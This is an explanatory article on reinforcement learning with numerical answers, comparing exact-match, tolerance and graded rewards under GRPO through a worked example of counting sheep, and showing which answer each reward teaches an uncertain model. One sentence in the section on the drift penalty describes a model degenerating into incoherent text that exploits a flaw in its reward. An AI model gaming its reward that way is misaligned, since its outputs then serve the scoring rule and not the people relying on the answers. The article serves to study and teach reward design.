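# Exact-match and graded rewards in reinforcement learning on numerical answers

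## How does reinforcement learning on numerical answers work?

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces several answers to a question, a rule called the reward scores each one, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Many questions have numerical answers, such as a count, a length or a price. Suppose a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images or video as input) is given a photograph of 40 sheep and asked how many there are. The designer of the training has to decide how to score an answer of 38. An exact-match reward gives 1 to the answer 40 and 0 to everything else, so 38 scores the same as 400. A graded reward falls as the error grows, so 38 scores almost as much as 40. The choice matters because a model can get closer to the truth on average without being exactly right more often, and vice versa.

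### The training loop

In *CrowdVLM-R1*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-VL to count, using 3,803 images that included aerial photographs of sheep. Each training step starts from a prompt containing the image, the question and instructions for formatting the reply. The model answers the same prompt several times (eight in this study), and the answers differ because it draws its words at random from a probability distribution. Each reply has reasoning between one pair of tags and a final number between another. In one sheep example, the model describes going through the picture row by row and then answers 15.

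Next, a program extracts the number. The accuracy score doesn't depend on the reasoning, though Wang and colleagues give a separate format reward of 1 for a correctly formatted reply. Extraction can be strict. *RSLiveBench-UAV* (2026), a benchmark of aerial images, accepts a count only if the response contains nothing but digits, so "about 40" would score zero.

An exact-match reward is usually 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). But "0/1 reward" doesn't always mean exact match. Wang and colleagues' baseline 0/1 reward gives 1 for any count within 50% of the truth, so for a crowd of 500, the answers 260, 500 and 740 all earn the same reward. This is a tolerance reward with a very wide margin, and training on it doesn't favor 500 over 490.

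The rewards still have to become an update. Most of the work on numerical answers uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer with the others in its group, the set of answers sampled for one prompt. Suppose the rewards of a group of $G$ answers have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. An answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ then has the advantage

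$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

The update makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning it scored above its group's average, and less likely if its advantage is negative. Every token in an answer, often a whole word or a digit or two, receives that answer's advantage. If the model miscounts one row of sheep, miscounts another in the opposite direction and still arrives at the correct total of 40, training reinforces both mistakes along with the rest of the answer.

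Take a group of four answers to the sheep question: 40, 38, 30 and 80. Under an exact-match reward they earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. The advantages are therefore:

| Sampled answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 1.73 |
| 38 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 30 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 80 | 0 | −0.58 |

The answer 38 is only two sheep short, but it gets the same negative advantage as 80, which is double the correct answer. The positive advantage for the correct answer, 40, is as large as the other three answers' negative advantages combined, so the advantages sum to zero. A format reward has no effect once every answer follows the format, because it adds 1 to both each reward and the mean, and the two cancel when the mean is subtracted.

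With 0/1 rewards, an answer's advantage depends only on whether it is correct and on the share of correct answers in its group. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows that if a share $p$ of the group is correct, each correct answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one has $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. A correct answer therefore gets a larger advantage when it is rare, 2.65 if one answer in eight is correct but only 0.38 if seven are. If no answer is correct, all rewards are equal and the group provides no training signal, so this case needs separate treatment.

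Implementations differ in small ways. Some use the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$, as in the derivation in *SPPO* (2026); the sheep group then gives 1.5 and −0.5. Many add a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero when all rewards agree, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. Whether to divide at all matters more. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the division favours questions whose answers vary little in correctness. One proposal is to omit the division, but that gives less weight to questions with only a few right answers, which may be the ones worth learning from.

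Clipping is one of two limits on the update. It restricts how far a single batch of answers can move the model. For each token, the algorithm computes the ratio of its current probability to its probability when it was sampled. Once that ratio passes a set limit in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further does not improve the objective. Clipping only matters when the algorithm makes several updates from the same answers, because every ratio is still 1 at the first update. *DeepSeekMath* made one update per batch, so clipping had no effect.

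The other limit on how far training moves the model is a penalty for drifting from its starting point. The penalty grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) explain in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that without such a penalty, a model can degenerate into incoherent text that happens to exploit a flaw in the reward. However, *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, omits the penalty.

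### Supervised fine-tuning on the same photograph

The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce given correct answers token by token, without sampling from the model. If the training data contain the answer 40, each step raises the probability of its tokens. *DeepSeekMath* describes SFT and GRPO with one formula, in which each update changes the probability of some text in proportion to a weight. SFT takes the text from a dataset and always uses a weight of 1, whereas GRPO samples the text from the model and uses a weight that depends on the advantage and can be negative. SFT can therefore lower an answer's probability only by raising another's.

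The standard SFT loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the reference answer. If the reference answer is 40 and the model gives it a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69 whether the other half goes to 39 or to 400. The loss therefore doesn't depend on how far a wrong answer is from the right one. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a target of 100, from which 101 and 200 each differ by one token. Numbers that are close together can even have no tokens in common. *Estimating Numbers without Regression* (2023) gives the example of 799 and 800, which share no tokens under a common tokenization method.

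SFT can take distance into account with a modified loss. *DEL* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes two such losses. The Number Token Loss adds a penalty for each digit, equal to the average distance between the model's likely digits and the correct one. DIST² Loss trains the model towards a target that gives some probability to digits near the correct one. Chen and colleagues object that both losses work on one token at a time, while the error depends on the whole number. In the sheep example, the Number Token Loss gives the same penalty for a 3 in place of the 4 in "40" whether the model would have gone on to write 39 or 30. A reward avoids this problem because the scoring program evaluates the complete number.

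Training can also produce closer answers without a distance term. Zheng and colleagues removed the term, trained instead for sharp and correct digit probabilities, and report higher accuracy and smaller numerical errors than with the two distance-based losses across seven mathematics benchmarks.

### A reward is not a regression loss

Training with a graded reward differs from ordinary regression. In regression, a model outputs a single value $\hat{y}$, and training minimises an error such as $(\hat{y} - y)^2$, where $y$ is the true value. The gradient of that error is $2(\hat{y} - y)$. If the truth is 40, the gradient is −20 for an output of 30 and +80 for an output of 80. Its sign gives the direction of the correction, up in the first case and down in the second, and its size grows with the mistake.

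A reward contains neither piece of information in that form. Cabral, Pang and colleagues (2026), who train models to produce exact coordinates for geometric figures, warn against confusing the two in *Internalizing Geometric Law*. They write that in reinforcement learning the reward acts "only as a scalar multiplier". It multiplies the change that would make the sampled text more likely. A reward of 0 for the answer 30 makes 30 less likely relative to its group, but it doesn't indicate that the correct answer is higher.

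In a simplified model, each possible count has its own adjustable score, and a higher score means a higher probability. After the group 40, 38, 30, 80, one GRPO step without the drift penalty raises the score of 40 and lowers the scores of 38, 30 and 80 by a third as much each. The scores of 39 and 41 do not change, because the advantages sum to zero and neither number was in the sample. A real network shares its parameters across all answers, so raising the score of 40 may well raise the scores of 39 and 41 too. How much they rise depends on how the network represents numbers, which the exact-match reward does not influence.

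A graded reward also does not indicate whether an answer was too high or too low. If the reward depends only on the size of the error, 30 and 50 earn the same when the true answer is 40. But when a group contains both 30 and 38, 38 earns more, so the update shifts probability from 30 to 38. Over many such groups, the model's counts can move upwards. This requires groups with answers that earn different rewards, and training can only reward a count directly if the model sometimes produces it.

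### Measuring the result

Three measures recur in the experiments. Exact accuracy is the share of test questions answered with exactly the right number. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the answer $\hat{y}_i$ and the true value $y_i$ over $n$ questions:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\hat{y}_i - y_i|$$

Lower is better, and the unit is that of the question, here sheep.

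The third measure, mean relative accuracy (MRA), comes from *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a benchmark of questions about videos of indoor spaces. The paper uses MRA because exact matching does not measure how close an estimate, such as a distance, is to the correct value. MRA sets ten limits on the relative error $|\hat{y} - y|/y$, from 50% down to 5% in steps of five points. An answer's score is the share of limits that its error is below. If there are 40 sheep, the answer 40 scores 100%. The answer 38 is off by exactly 5%, so it fails the strictest limit and scores 90%, while 30 scores 50% and 80 scores 0%. *ReVSI* (2026), a later benchmark of the same kind, keeps this definition. *RSLiveBench-UAV* also accepts an error equal to the limit, so 38 scores 100% there.

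Full marks on MRA therefore do not mean a correct answer. The measure is lenient with large numbers and severe with small ones: 399 for 400 scores 100%, but 3 for 4 scores only 50%. Two imaginary models, each tested on four photographs of 40 sheep, show how far the measures can separate (MRA as Yang and colleagues define it):

| Answers | Exact accuracy | MAE | MRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 38, 30, 80 | 25% | 13 | 60% |
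| 39, 39, 41, 41 | 0% | 1 | 100% |

Exact accuracy and MAE can also rank methods differently when real models are tested. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested how models count under different instructions, without any training. On 272 images of dots, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the exact count 52.9% of the time when it had to answer at once and 77.2% when it reasoned step by step, but its MAE rose from 1.2 to 3.0. Over 272 images, that increase adds up to about 490 dots, and ten answers that were each off by fifty would be enough to produce it. When a script cut each image into four overlapping tiles and the model listed the objects in each, exact accuracy was 64.0%, lower than with step-by-step reasoning, but MAE was only 0.8.

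Exact accuracy and mean absolute error (MAE) often improve together. *Counting Circuits* (2026) reports a training method that raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's exact accuracy on real photographs from 42.2% to 47.9% and cut its MAE from 1.38 to 1.15. An improvement in one measure is therefore some reason to expect an improvement in the other, but a weak reason when a few very large errors can dominate the average.

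## How can a reward depend on the size of an error?

A graded reward can fall in many ways as the error grows. Designers measure either the absolute error, $e = |\hat{y} - y|$, or the relative error, $d = e/y$, which is the error as a share of the true value.

### Formulas that use relative error

Wang and colleagues' baseline is the tolerance reward that gives 1 whenever $d$ is below 0.5. Their graded reward has the same cut-off, but inside it the reward falls in a straight line:

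$$r = \begin{cases} 1.5 - d & \text{if } d < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every answer inside the cut-off therefore earns more than 1. Wang and colleagues chose this range instead of 0.5 to 1 so that accuracy would count for more than the format reward. It also means that the reward drops by 1 point just past the cut-off, while a perfect answer earns only 0.5 more than one just inside it.

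Liu, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *REC-RL*, train models to count objects that fit a description, such as "green pears on the table". They keep the 50% cut-off but use a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve inside it, $r = \exp(-20d^2)$. A Gaussian is close to zero three standard deviations from its centre. Placing that point at a 50% error gives a coefficient of 18, which they raised to 20 to sharpen the peak. They argue that linear rewards often miss fine differences in counting. But near the exact answer, their curve is flatter than Wang and colleagues' line. A 1% error lowers the reward by 0.002 on the curve and 0.01 on the line. The curve is steepest at an error of about 16%, so if the true count is 40 sheep, the difference in reward between answers of 34 and 33 is about eight times the difference between 40 and 39.

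A much narrower curve comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?*, who train models to read values off charts that have no number labels. Their reward is a quadratic that reaches zero at an error of 2%:

$$r = \left(1 - \frac{d}{0.02}\right)^2 \quad \text{if } d < 0.02, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The formula is steepest for small errors, although the paper describes its slope there as gentle. An error of 0.2% lowers the reward by 0.19, and an error of 1% leaves only 0.25. The paper's reason for the 2% limit is that human estimates "consistently fall within a 2% error margin", but people answered only 78.6% of its benchmark correctly under that limit.

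Some designers use the test measure as the reward. *Chain-of-Spatial-Thoughts* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2026) rewards numerical answers by their mean relative accuracy (MRA), and *From Correspondence to Actions* (2026) does the same for distances and depths. If the true count is 40 sheep, answers of 39, 40 and 41 all earn full marks under MRA, so the reward doesn't train the model to choose the exact count over the other two.

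### Formulas that use absolute error

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Bench*, train a model to estimate sizes and distances in rooms, in metres. Their reward is the sum of two parts. The first decays exponentially with the error, $r = \exp(-e)$. The second is stepped: 1 for an error below 0.25 m, 0.05 from there to 0.5 m, 0.01 up to 1 m and 0 beyond. If the answers were whole-number counts, the stepped part would be an exact-match reward, because every wrong count is off by at least 1. The sum would then be a composite reward, meaning a graded reward plus a bonus for a fully correct answer.

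*Beyond Exact Match* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also uses steps to reward counts of parts on circuit boards. An exact count earns 1, a count off by one earns 0.8, and a count off by two earns 0.6. For larger errors, the reward is the smaller of two decaying scores, one based on the absolute error and the other on the relative error.

*World2VLM* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asks a model how far a camera moved or turned between two images. The numerical reward is 1 for errors up to an inner limit, then falls linearly to 0 at an outer limit and stays there for larger errors. The limits are 0.5 and 5 metres for movements, and 5 and 90 degrees for turns.

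Squared errors appear in two very different forms. Chen and colleagues use the negative squared error, $r = -(\hat{y} - y)^2$, after rescaling the values. The best possible reward is 0, and the formula sets no lower limit. Jiao, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Operator*, instead put the squared error through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps the reward between 0 and 1:

$$r = \frac{2}{1 + \exp(k e^2)}$$

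The number $k$ sets how steeply the reward falls, and they raise it from about 1 to about 100 in the course of training.

### The same four answers under each formula

The table applies these formulas to the answers 40, 38, 30 and 80 when the true count is 40 sheep. Several are meant for metres or chart values, so the table compares their shapes, not how well they suit counting.

| Reward | 40 | 38 | 30 | 80 |
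|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadratic, zero at 2% relative error | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sigmoid of squared error, $k = 1$ | 1 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Exponential in absolute error | 1 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Steps for errors of 0, 1 and 2, then decay | 1 | 0.60 | under 0.60 | under 0.60 |
| Linear between errors of 0.5 and 5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| MRA | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
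| Gaussian in relative error, cut off at 50% | 1 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Linear in relative error, cut off at 50% | 1.50 | 1.45 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Tolerance of 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Negative squared error | 0 | −4 | −100 | −1,600 |

The answer 38 can earn anything from zero to full reward, depending on the reward function. Although the quadratic reward is graded, it gives these four answers the same scores as exact match does. Knowing that a reward is graded is therefore very little help in predicting how it will score a near miss.

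GRPO's normalisation cancels any constant added to all four rewards and any positive factor that multiplies them, so the advantages depend on how the gaps between rewards compare with one another. Under exact match, 38 has an advantage of −0.58. Under the exponential reward, its advantage rises only to −0.36, so training still makes 38 less likely. Under the Gaussian reward, its advantage is 0.91, close to the correct answer's 1.03.

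The answer 30 has an advantage of −0.64 under the Gaussian reward but 0.33 under Wang and colleagues' linear reward, where the only large gap in reward is between 80 and the other answers. In this group, the linear reward makes the model more likely to give a count that is ten sheep short.

### Absolute or relative error

A miss of one sheep is serious in a flock of 4 and trivial in a flock of 400. Relative error reflects this difference, while absolute error is 1 in both cases. The next table gives the reward for an answer that is one too low, at three true counts.

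| Reward | 3 for 4 | 39 for 40 | 399 for 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential in absolute error | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Steps for errors of 0, 1 and 2, then decay | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Quadratic, zero at 2% relative error | 0 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Gaussian in relative error | 0.29 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| MRA | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear in relative error (maximum 1.5) | 1.25 | 1.48 | 1.50 |

With relative error, a single formula can be strict for small numbers and lenient for large ones. The quadratic reward is the same as exact match for whole-number counts up to 50 and gives partial credit only above that. The Gaussian reward separates 3 from 4, but when the correct count is 400, an answer of 399 earns only about 0.0001 less than the exact answer. This gap between an exact answer and the best near miss matters if the aim is exact accuracy, and it shrinks under most relative-error formulas as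 the numbers grow. Li and colleagues' stepped reward keeps the gap at 0.2 at every size.

Absolute error has the opposite weakness, because the same tolerance is loose for small quantities and strict for large ones. Xi and colleagues' stepped reward gives full marks to any answer within 25 cm of the true value. For an object 30 cm tall, any answer between 5 and 55 cm gets full marks, while for a distance of 10 metres the answer must be within 2.5%.

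Absolute error also depends on the unit, unlike relative error. The opening figure of Yang and colleagues' benchmark paper includes a question about the distance between a keyboard and a television in metres, and another about the height of a stool in centimetres. Under the exponential reward, an error of 20 cm gives a reward of 0.82 if the answer is in metres, but about two billionths if it is in centimetres, because the error is then 20 instead of 0.2.

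One remedy is to set separate limits for each unit, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues do. Errors of 2, 10 and 40 metres earn rewards of 0.67, 0 and 0, while errors of 2, 10 and 40 degrees earn 1, 0.94 and 0.59. Chen and colleagues instead rescale the values. For tables of data, they subtract the training mean and divide by the training standard deviation. For predicting the memory use and running time of programs, where extreme values are common, they map the values onto a standard bell curve by rank.

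With negative squared error, the choice of unit doesn't matter in GRPO. Changing from metres to centimetres multiplies every reward in a group by 10,000, and GRPO cancels that factor when it divides by the group's standard deviation. The division doesn't remove the effect of the unit from formulas with a fixed width, such as the exponential, because changing the unit alters the shape of the reward and not only its scale. The unit also matters in algorithms that skip the division, including ReMax, the other algorithm that Chen and colleagues test.

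Relative error fails when the true value is zero, since it divides by that value. Designers have handled the case differently:

- Schofield and colleagues reward only an answer of exactly zero.
- Liu and colleagues replace the zero in the denominator with a small constant. Any wrong count then has an enormous relative error and earns nothing, so the effect is the same.
- Li and colleagues switch to absolute error, so an answer of 1 still earns 0.8 when nothing is there to count.
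- Zhang, Li and colleagues define their reward only for non-zero values.

Wang and colleagues' formula makes no provision for zero, but the smallest count in their training data is 1.

### Bounded or unbounded penalties

Most of these rewards cannot fall below zero, so they score 80 and 400 the same when the correct answer is 40 sheep. Negative squared error gives them different scores, but one large error can obscure smaller differences within a group. In the group 40, 38, 30 and 80, the answer 80 scores −1,600 and raises the standard deviation of the rewards to about 680. The advantages of 40 and 38 are then 0.627 and 0.622, so the correct answer is barely favored. If the last answer were 44 instead of 80, the gap between the advantages of 40 and 38 would be 0.10, about 17 times as large.

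Chen and colleagues limit this effect in their experiment on programs by capping the penalty at −50, which corresponds to an error of about seven standard deviations. Jiao and colleagues also argue for a bounded reward because raw squared errors produce very large updates early in training and very small ones later. That argument is weaker for GRPO, which rescales the rewards in every group to the same spread, but the rescaling doesn't remove the distortion inside a group.

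An unbounded penalty also makes it harder to score replies that contain no usable number. With a reward between 0 and 1, such a reply can earn 0, the lowest score. But 0 is the score of a perfect answer under negative squared error, so the designer has to choose a penalty. Jiao and colleagues assign these replies a maximum error that depends on the type of question.

### How wide the rewarded region should be

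The width of the region that earns partial credit determines which mistakes receive different rewards. If the region covers nearly every plausible answer, even poor answers earn partial credit. In Zhang, Wu and colleagues' data, a single movement is at most 6 metres long, and partial credit extends to errors of 5 metres. Suppose the camera moved forward 4.3 metres and the model answers 2.3. The numerical part of the reward is 0.67. Credit for a valid format and the correct direction brings the total to about 0.82 out of 1, although the distance is off by almost half.

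The region where answers earn a reward can also be too narrow. If none of the sampled answers falls inside it, they all earn zero, just as they would under exact match.

### Exact match as the narrowest graded reward

Exact match is not a separate kind of reward so much as one end of a scale. Take the exponential reward with an adjustable width $w$:

$$r = \exp(-e/w)$$

The correct answer earns 1 at any width $w$. The answer 38 earns 0.82 if $w$ is 10, 0.14 if $w$ is 1 and 0.02 if $w$ is 0.5. As $w$ approaches zero, so does the reward for any wrong answer, which leaves an exact-match reward. A tolerance reward also becomes exact match as its margin shrinks to zero.

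Jiao and colleagues point out this limit for their sigmoid, in which a larger $k$ means a smaller width. How close their reward comes to exact match depends on the quantity being predicted. At $k = 100$, a count that is off by one earns practically nothing, so the reward for counts is already effectively exact match. For a distance in metres, an error of 10 cm still earns 0.54.

For large $w$, the reward is approximately $1 - e/w$. All rewards approach 1 as $w$ grows, but GRPO still has a signal because it cancels both the constant 1 and the factor $1/w$. The advantages therefore approach those given by using the negative absolute error as the reward. The same calculation for a Gaussian without a cut-off, or for Jiao and colleagues' sigmoid, leads to the negative squared error. Under GRPO, increasing the width thus moves training from exact match towards an ordinary measure of distance.

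A bonus for the exact answer adds a second adjustment. If $b$ is the share of the reward reserved for a fully correct answer and $g$ is a graded reward with a maximum of 1, a composite reward can take the form

$$r = (1 - b)\,g + b \cdot [\hat{y} = y]$$

where the bracket is 1 for an exact answer and 0 otherwise. Setting $b$ to 1 gives exact match again, whatever the width of $g$. Li and colleagues' steps behave like a bonus of 0.2, since no wrong count can earn more than 0.8.

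An experiment that compares "graded" with "exact-match" training therefore compares only two points on this scale, and its result may not hold for a wider or narrower reward. The word "binary" can also refer to rewards at opposite ends of the scale. Jiao and colleagues use it for exact match, the limit of their sigmoid. Wang and colleagues use it for a tolerance of 50%, so their graded reward is the stricter of the two they compare. A gain over that baseline is evidence that it helps to distinguish between answers within a wide margin, not that partial credit beats exact match.

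## What answer does each reward teach an uncertain model to give?

A model often cannot work out the right number from its input. Suppose it has to count the sheep in a foggy photograph. Among the training photographs that look the same to the model, 40% contain 10 sheep, 25% contain 12 and 35% contain 20. A well-informed model would assign these probabilities to the three counts. It still has to answer with one number, and the best number depends on the reward.

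The same problem arises in forecasting. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) argues that asking for a single forecast makes little sense without telling the forecaster how it will be scored, because two forecasters with the same knowledge can rightly give different numbers if they assume different scoring rules.

### The best answer under each reward

Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the true count is $y$. The expected reward of an answer $x$ is its average reward over the possible true counts, weighted by $p(y)$.

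Under an exact-match reward, an answer $x$ earns 1 with probability $p(x)$ and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is $p(x)$, so the best answer is the most probable one, called the mode, which is 10 in the example.

If the reward is the negative absolute error, raising the answer by one sheep increases the reward when the true count is higher than the answer and lowers it otherwise. Raising the answer therefore increases the expected reward as long as more than half of the probability lies above it. The probability that the count is above 10 is 0.60, so a higher answer than 10 is better. The probability that it is above 12 is only 0.35, so going higher than 12 is worse. The best answer is 12, the median.

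For the negative squared error, the expected penalty splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-y)^2\big] = (x-\mu)^2 + \text{variance of } y$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the possible counts. The answer $x$ affects only the first term, which is zero when $x = \mu$. The mean is 0.40 × 10 + 0.25 × 12 + 0.35 × 20 = 14, so squared error teaches the model to answer 14, although none of these photographs contains 14 sheep.

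| Answer | Exact accuracy | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error | Expected relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 4.0 | 36 | 21.7% |
| 12 | 25% | 3.6 | 24 | 22.0% |
| 14 | 0% | 4.2 | 20 | 30.7% |

According to Gneiting, the best answer under a tolerance reward with margin $c$ is the midpoint of the interval of width $2c$ that contains the most probability. As the margin shrinks, this midpoint approaches the mode. With a margin of one sheep, the best answer is 11, which is never exactly right but earns the reward with probability 0.65, when the truth is 10 or 12. With a margin of five, the best answer is 15, which is also never exactly right but always earns the reward.

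### Relative error favours low answers

The expected relative error of an answer is

$$\sum_y p(y)\,\frac{|x-y|}{y} = \sum_y \frac{p(y)}{y}\,|x-y|$$

This is an expected absolute error in which each count has the weight $p(y)/y$ instead of $p(y)$. The best answer is again a median, but with extra weight on small counts. In the example, the weights are 0.040 for 10, 0.021 for 12 and 0.018 for 20. The count 10 has 51% of the total weight, so relative error teaches the model to answer 10. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models* (De Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues, 2016) proves the same equivalence for training regression models.

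The pull towards low answers can be strong enough to favour an answer that is clearly less likely to be right. If the truth is 20 with probability 0.60 and 10 with probability 0.40, the answer 10 has an expected relative error of 30% and the answer 20 has one of 40%. This is because answering 10 when the truth is 20 is an error of 50%, while answering 20 when the truth is 10 is an error of 100%. The pull is small when the possible counts are close together, as with 399 and 401.

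Gneiting demonstrates the bias with a simulated asset price that fluctuates widely. One forecaster knows the process behind the price and always reports the true mean. Another reports 0.05 every day, and his average relative error is about one-eighteenth as large. Gneiting warns that this measure, which he calls absolute percentage error, tends to support "severe underforecasts". *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) adds that always forecasting zero gives a relative error of 100%, which beats any forecast with a higher average error.

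The pessimist also has a slightly lower mean absolute error (MAE) than the informed forecaster, 0.96 against 0.97, but for a different reason. The informed forecaster reports the mean, whereas the median minimises expected absolute error. Reporting the median with the same knowledge gives an MAE of 0.86.

### Cut-offs and rounded peaks

A lower limit on the reward can change the best answer. Wang and colleagues' linear reward cuts off at a relative error of 50%, so if the truth is 20, the answer 10 earns nothing, while 11 earns 1.05. Over the three possible counts, the expected reward is 0.93 for 10 and about 1.28 for both 11 and 12. The best whole number is narrowly 11, as it is under Liu and colleagues' Gaussian reward and mean relative accuracy (MRA). Under unbounded relative error, the best answer is 10, the most probable count, so all three bounded rewards move the model from that count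 to 11, which is never correct.

The width of the reward matters as well. Feng, Fan and Suykens (2017), in *A Statistical Learning Approach to Modal Regression*, study regression that maximises a Gaussian score, $\exp(-(x-y)^2/\sigma^2)$. They show that it targets the mode as the width $\sigma$ shrinks to zero. A very wide Gaussian acts like negative squared error, so its target is the mean. In the sheep example, the best whole-number answer moves from one to the other:

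| Width $\sigma$ | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer | 10 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

The answers 11 and 13 result from the rounded top of the curve. A near miss there loses almost no reward, so 11 gets most of the reward whether the truth is 10 or 12. A reward with a sharp point, such as the exponential $\exp(-e/w)$, doesn't have this effect because it falls fastest right next to the correct answer. A compromise between two possible counts therefore always earns less than the better of the two. In the example, the exponential teaches 10 for any width $w$ below about 9.4 and 12 for any larger width.

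The shape of a reward can therefore matter even when a designer intends only to change its scale. *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) trains models to predict quantities with either a linear or a Gaussian reward, and presents the two as ways of turning an error into a reward. The linear reward teaches a model to give the median, while the answer taught by the Gaussian reward depends on the Gaussian's width.

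### Lower error with fewer exact answers

Suppose one model has learned perfectly from an exact-match reward and another from the negative absolute error. On the foggy photographs, the first always answers 10 and the second always answers 12. The second has a lower MAE (3.6 versus 4.0) but also a lower exact accuracy (25% versus 40%). A graded reward can therefore reduce both the average error and the share of exact answers, so a fall in exact accuracy does not by itself mean that training went wrong.

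A graded reward can lower one measure of error while raising another. The model trained on squared error answers 14, and its MAE of 4.2 is worse than that of the exact-match model. It does better only on squared error, because it avoids the miss of ten sheep when the truth is 20.

When the model is certain of the count, all these rewards teach the same answer except tolerance rewards, which accept any answer within their margin. Exact match and absolute error also agree whenever one count has a probability above one half, because that count is both the mode and the median. Squared error can still teach a different answer. If the true count is 10 with probability 0.60 and 20 with probability 0.40, squared error again teaches 14, while the other two teach 10.

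Whether different rewards teach different answers also depends on the shape of the model's uncertainty. Gneiting cites Granger's 1969 result that if the probabilities are symmetric around a single peak, the mean, median and mode coincide, and a broad class of symmetric error measures all lead to the same answer. A model that may have miscounted by one in either direction is close to this case. A model that can't tell whether a dark patch is a hedge or eight more sheep is far from it, because its probability is split between two counts that are eight apart.

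### Why training favours one fixed answer

The model can vary its answer between samples. It could answer 10 in 40% of them, 12 in 25% and 20 in 35%, in line with its uncertainty. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the correct counts trains the model toward this spread, because the standard loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies.

Reinforcement learning instead favors always giving the answer with the highest expected reward. Varying the answers cannot do better, because the model's expected reward is then a weighted average of the answers' expected rewards, and an average cannot exceed its highest member. Under exact match, a model that samples answers in line with its uncertainty is right 34.5% of the time (0.40² + 0.25² + 0.35²), while a model that always answers 10 is right 40% of the time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better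 viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that the optimum would put all the probability on the best answer even if training tried every possible answer equally often, so poor exploration is not the cause.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model preserves some of the spread. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $R(x)$ the expected reward of an answer and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, Korbak and colleagues show that the optimum is

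$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,\exp\big(R(x)/\beta\big)$$

If a starting model samples 10, 12 and 20 in line with its uncertainty and is then trained with exact match, the optimum depends on the weight of the KL penalty, $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum gives 10 a probability of 60%, 12 about 8% and 20 about 32%. With $\beta = 0.001$, 10 becomes about $6 \times 10^{21}$ times as likely as 20. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as a commonly used value, so in practice the penalty may do little to preserve the spread of answers.

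It is less clear which answer a reward teaches when several tie for the best score. Wang and colleagues' 50% tolerance reward, for example, gives full marks to 11, 12, 13 and 14 whichever of the three counts is true. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, the optimal model under a penalty gives equally rewarded answers in the same proportions as the starting model. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the more frequent of two equally good answers receives larger updates, so its lead grows. By their equation, this growth slows as the worse answers disappear. On either account, the model's choice among tied answers depends on its earlier tendencies, which may contribute to the bunched predictions seen in crowd counting.

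### How GRPO's division shifts the target

The calculations so far assume that training maximises the average reward. GRPO departs from this when it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which can change the answer the model learns to give.

Each photograph has one true count, $y$, so the errors of all answers in its group are divided by the same number. If the reward is the plain negative relative error, $1/y$ is a common factor, which GRPO cancels when it divides by the group's standard deviation. The updates are then identical to those for absolute error, and the bias towards low answers disappears. In the bounded formulas, $y$ also sets the position of the cut-off or the width of the curve, so GRPO doesn't fully cancel its effect.

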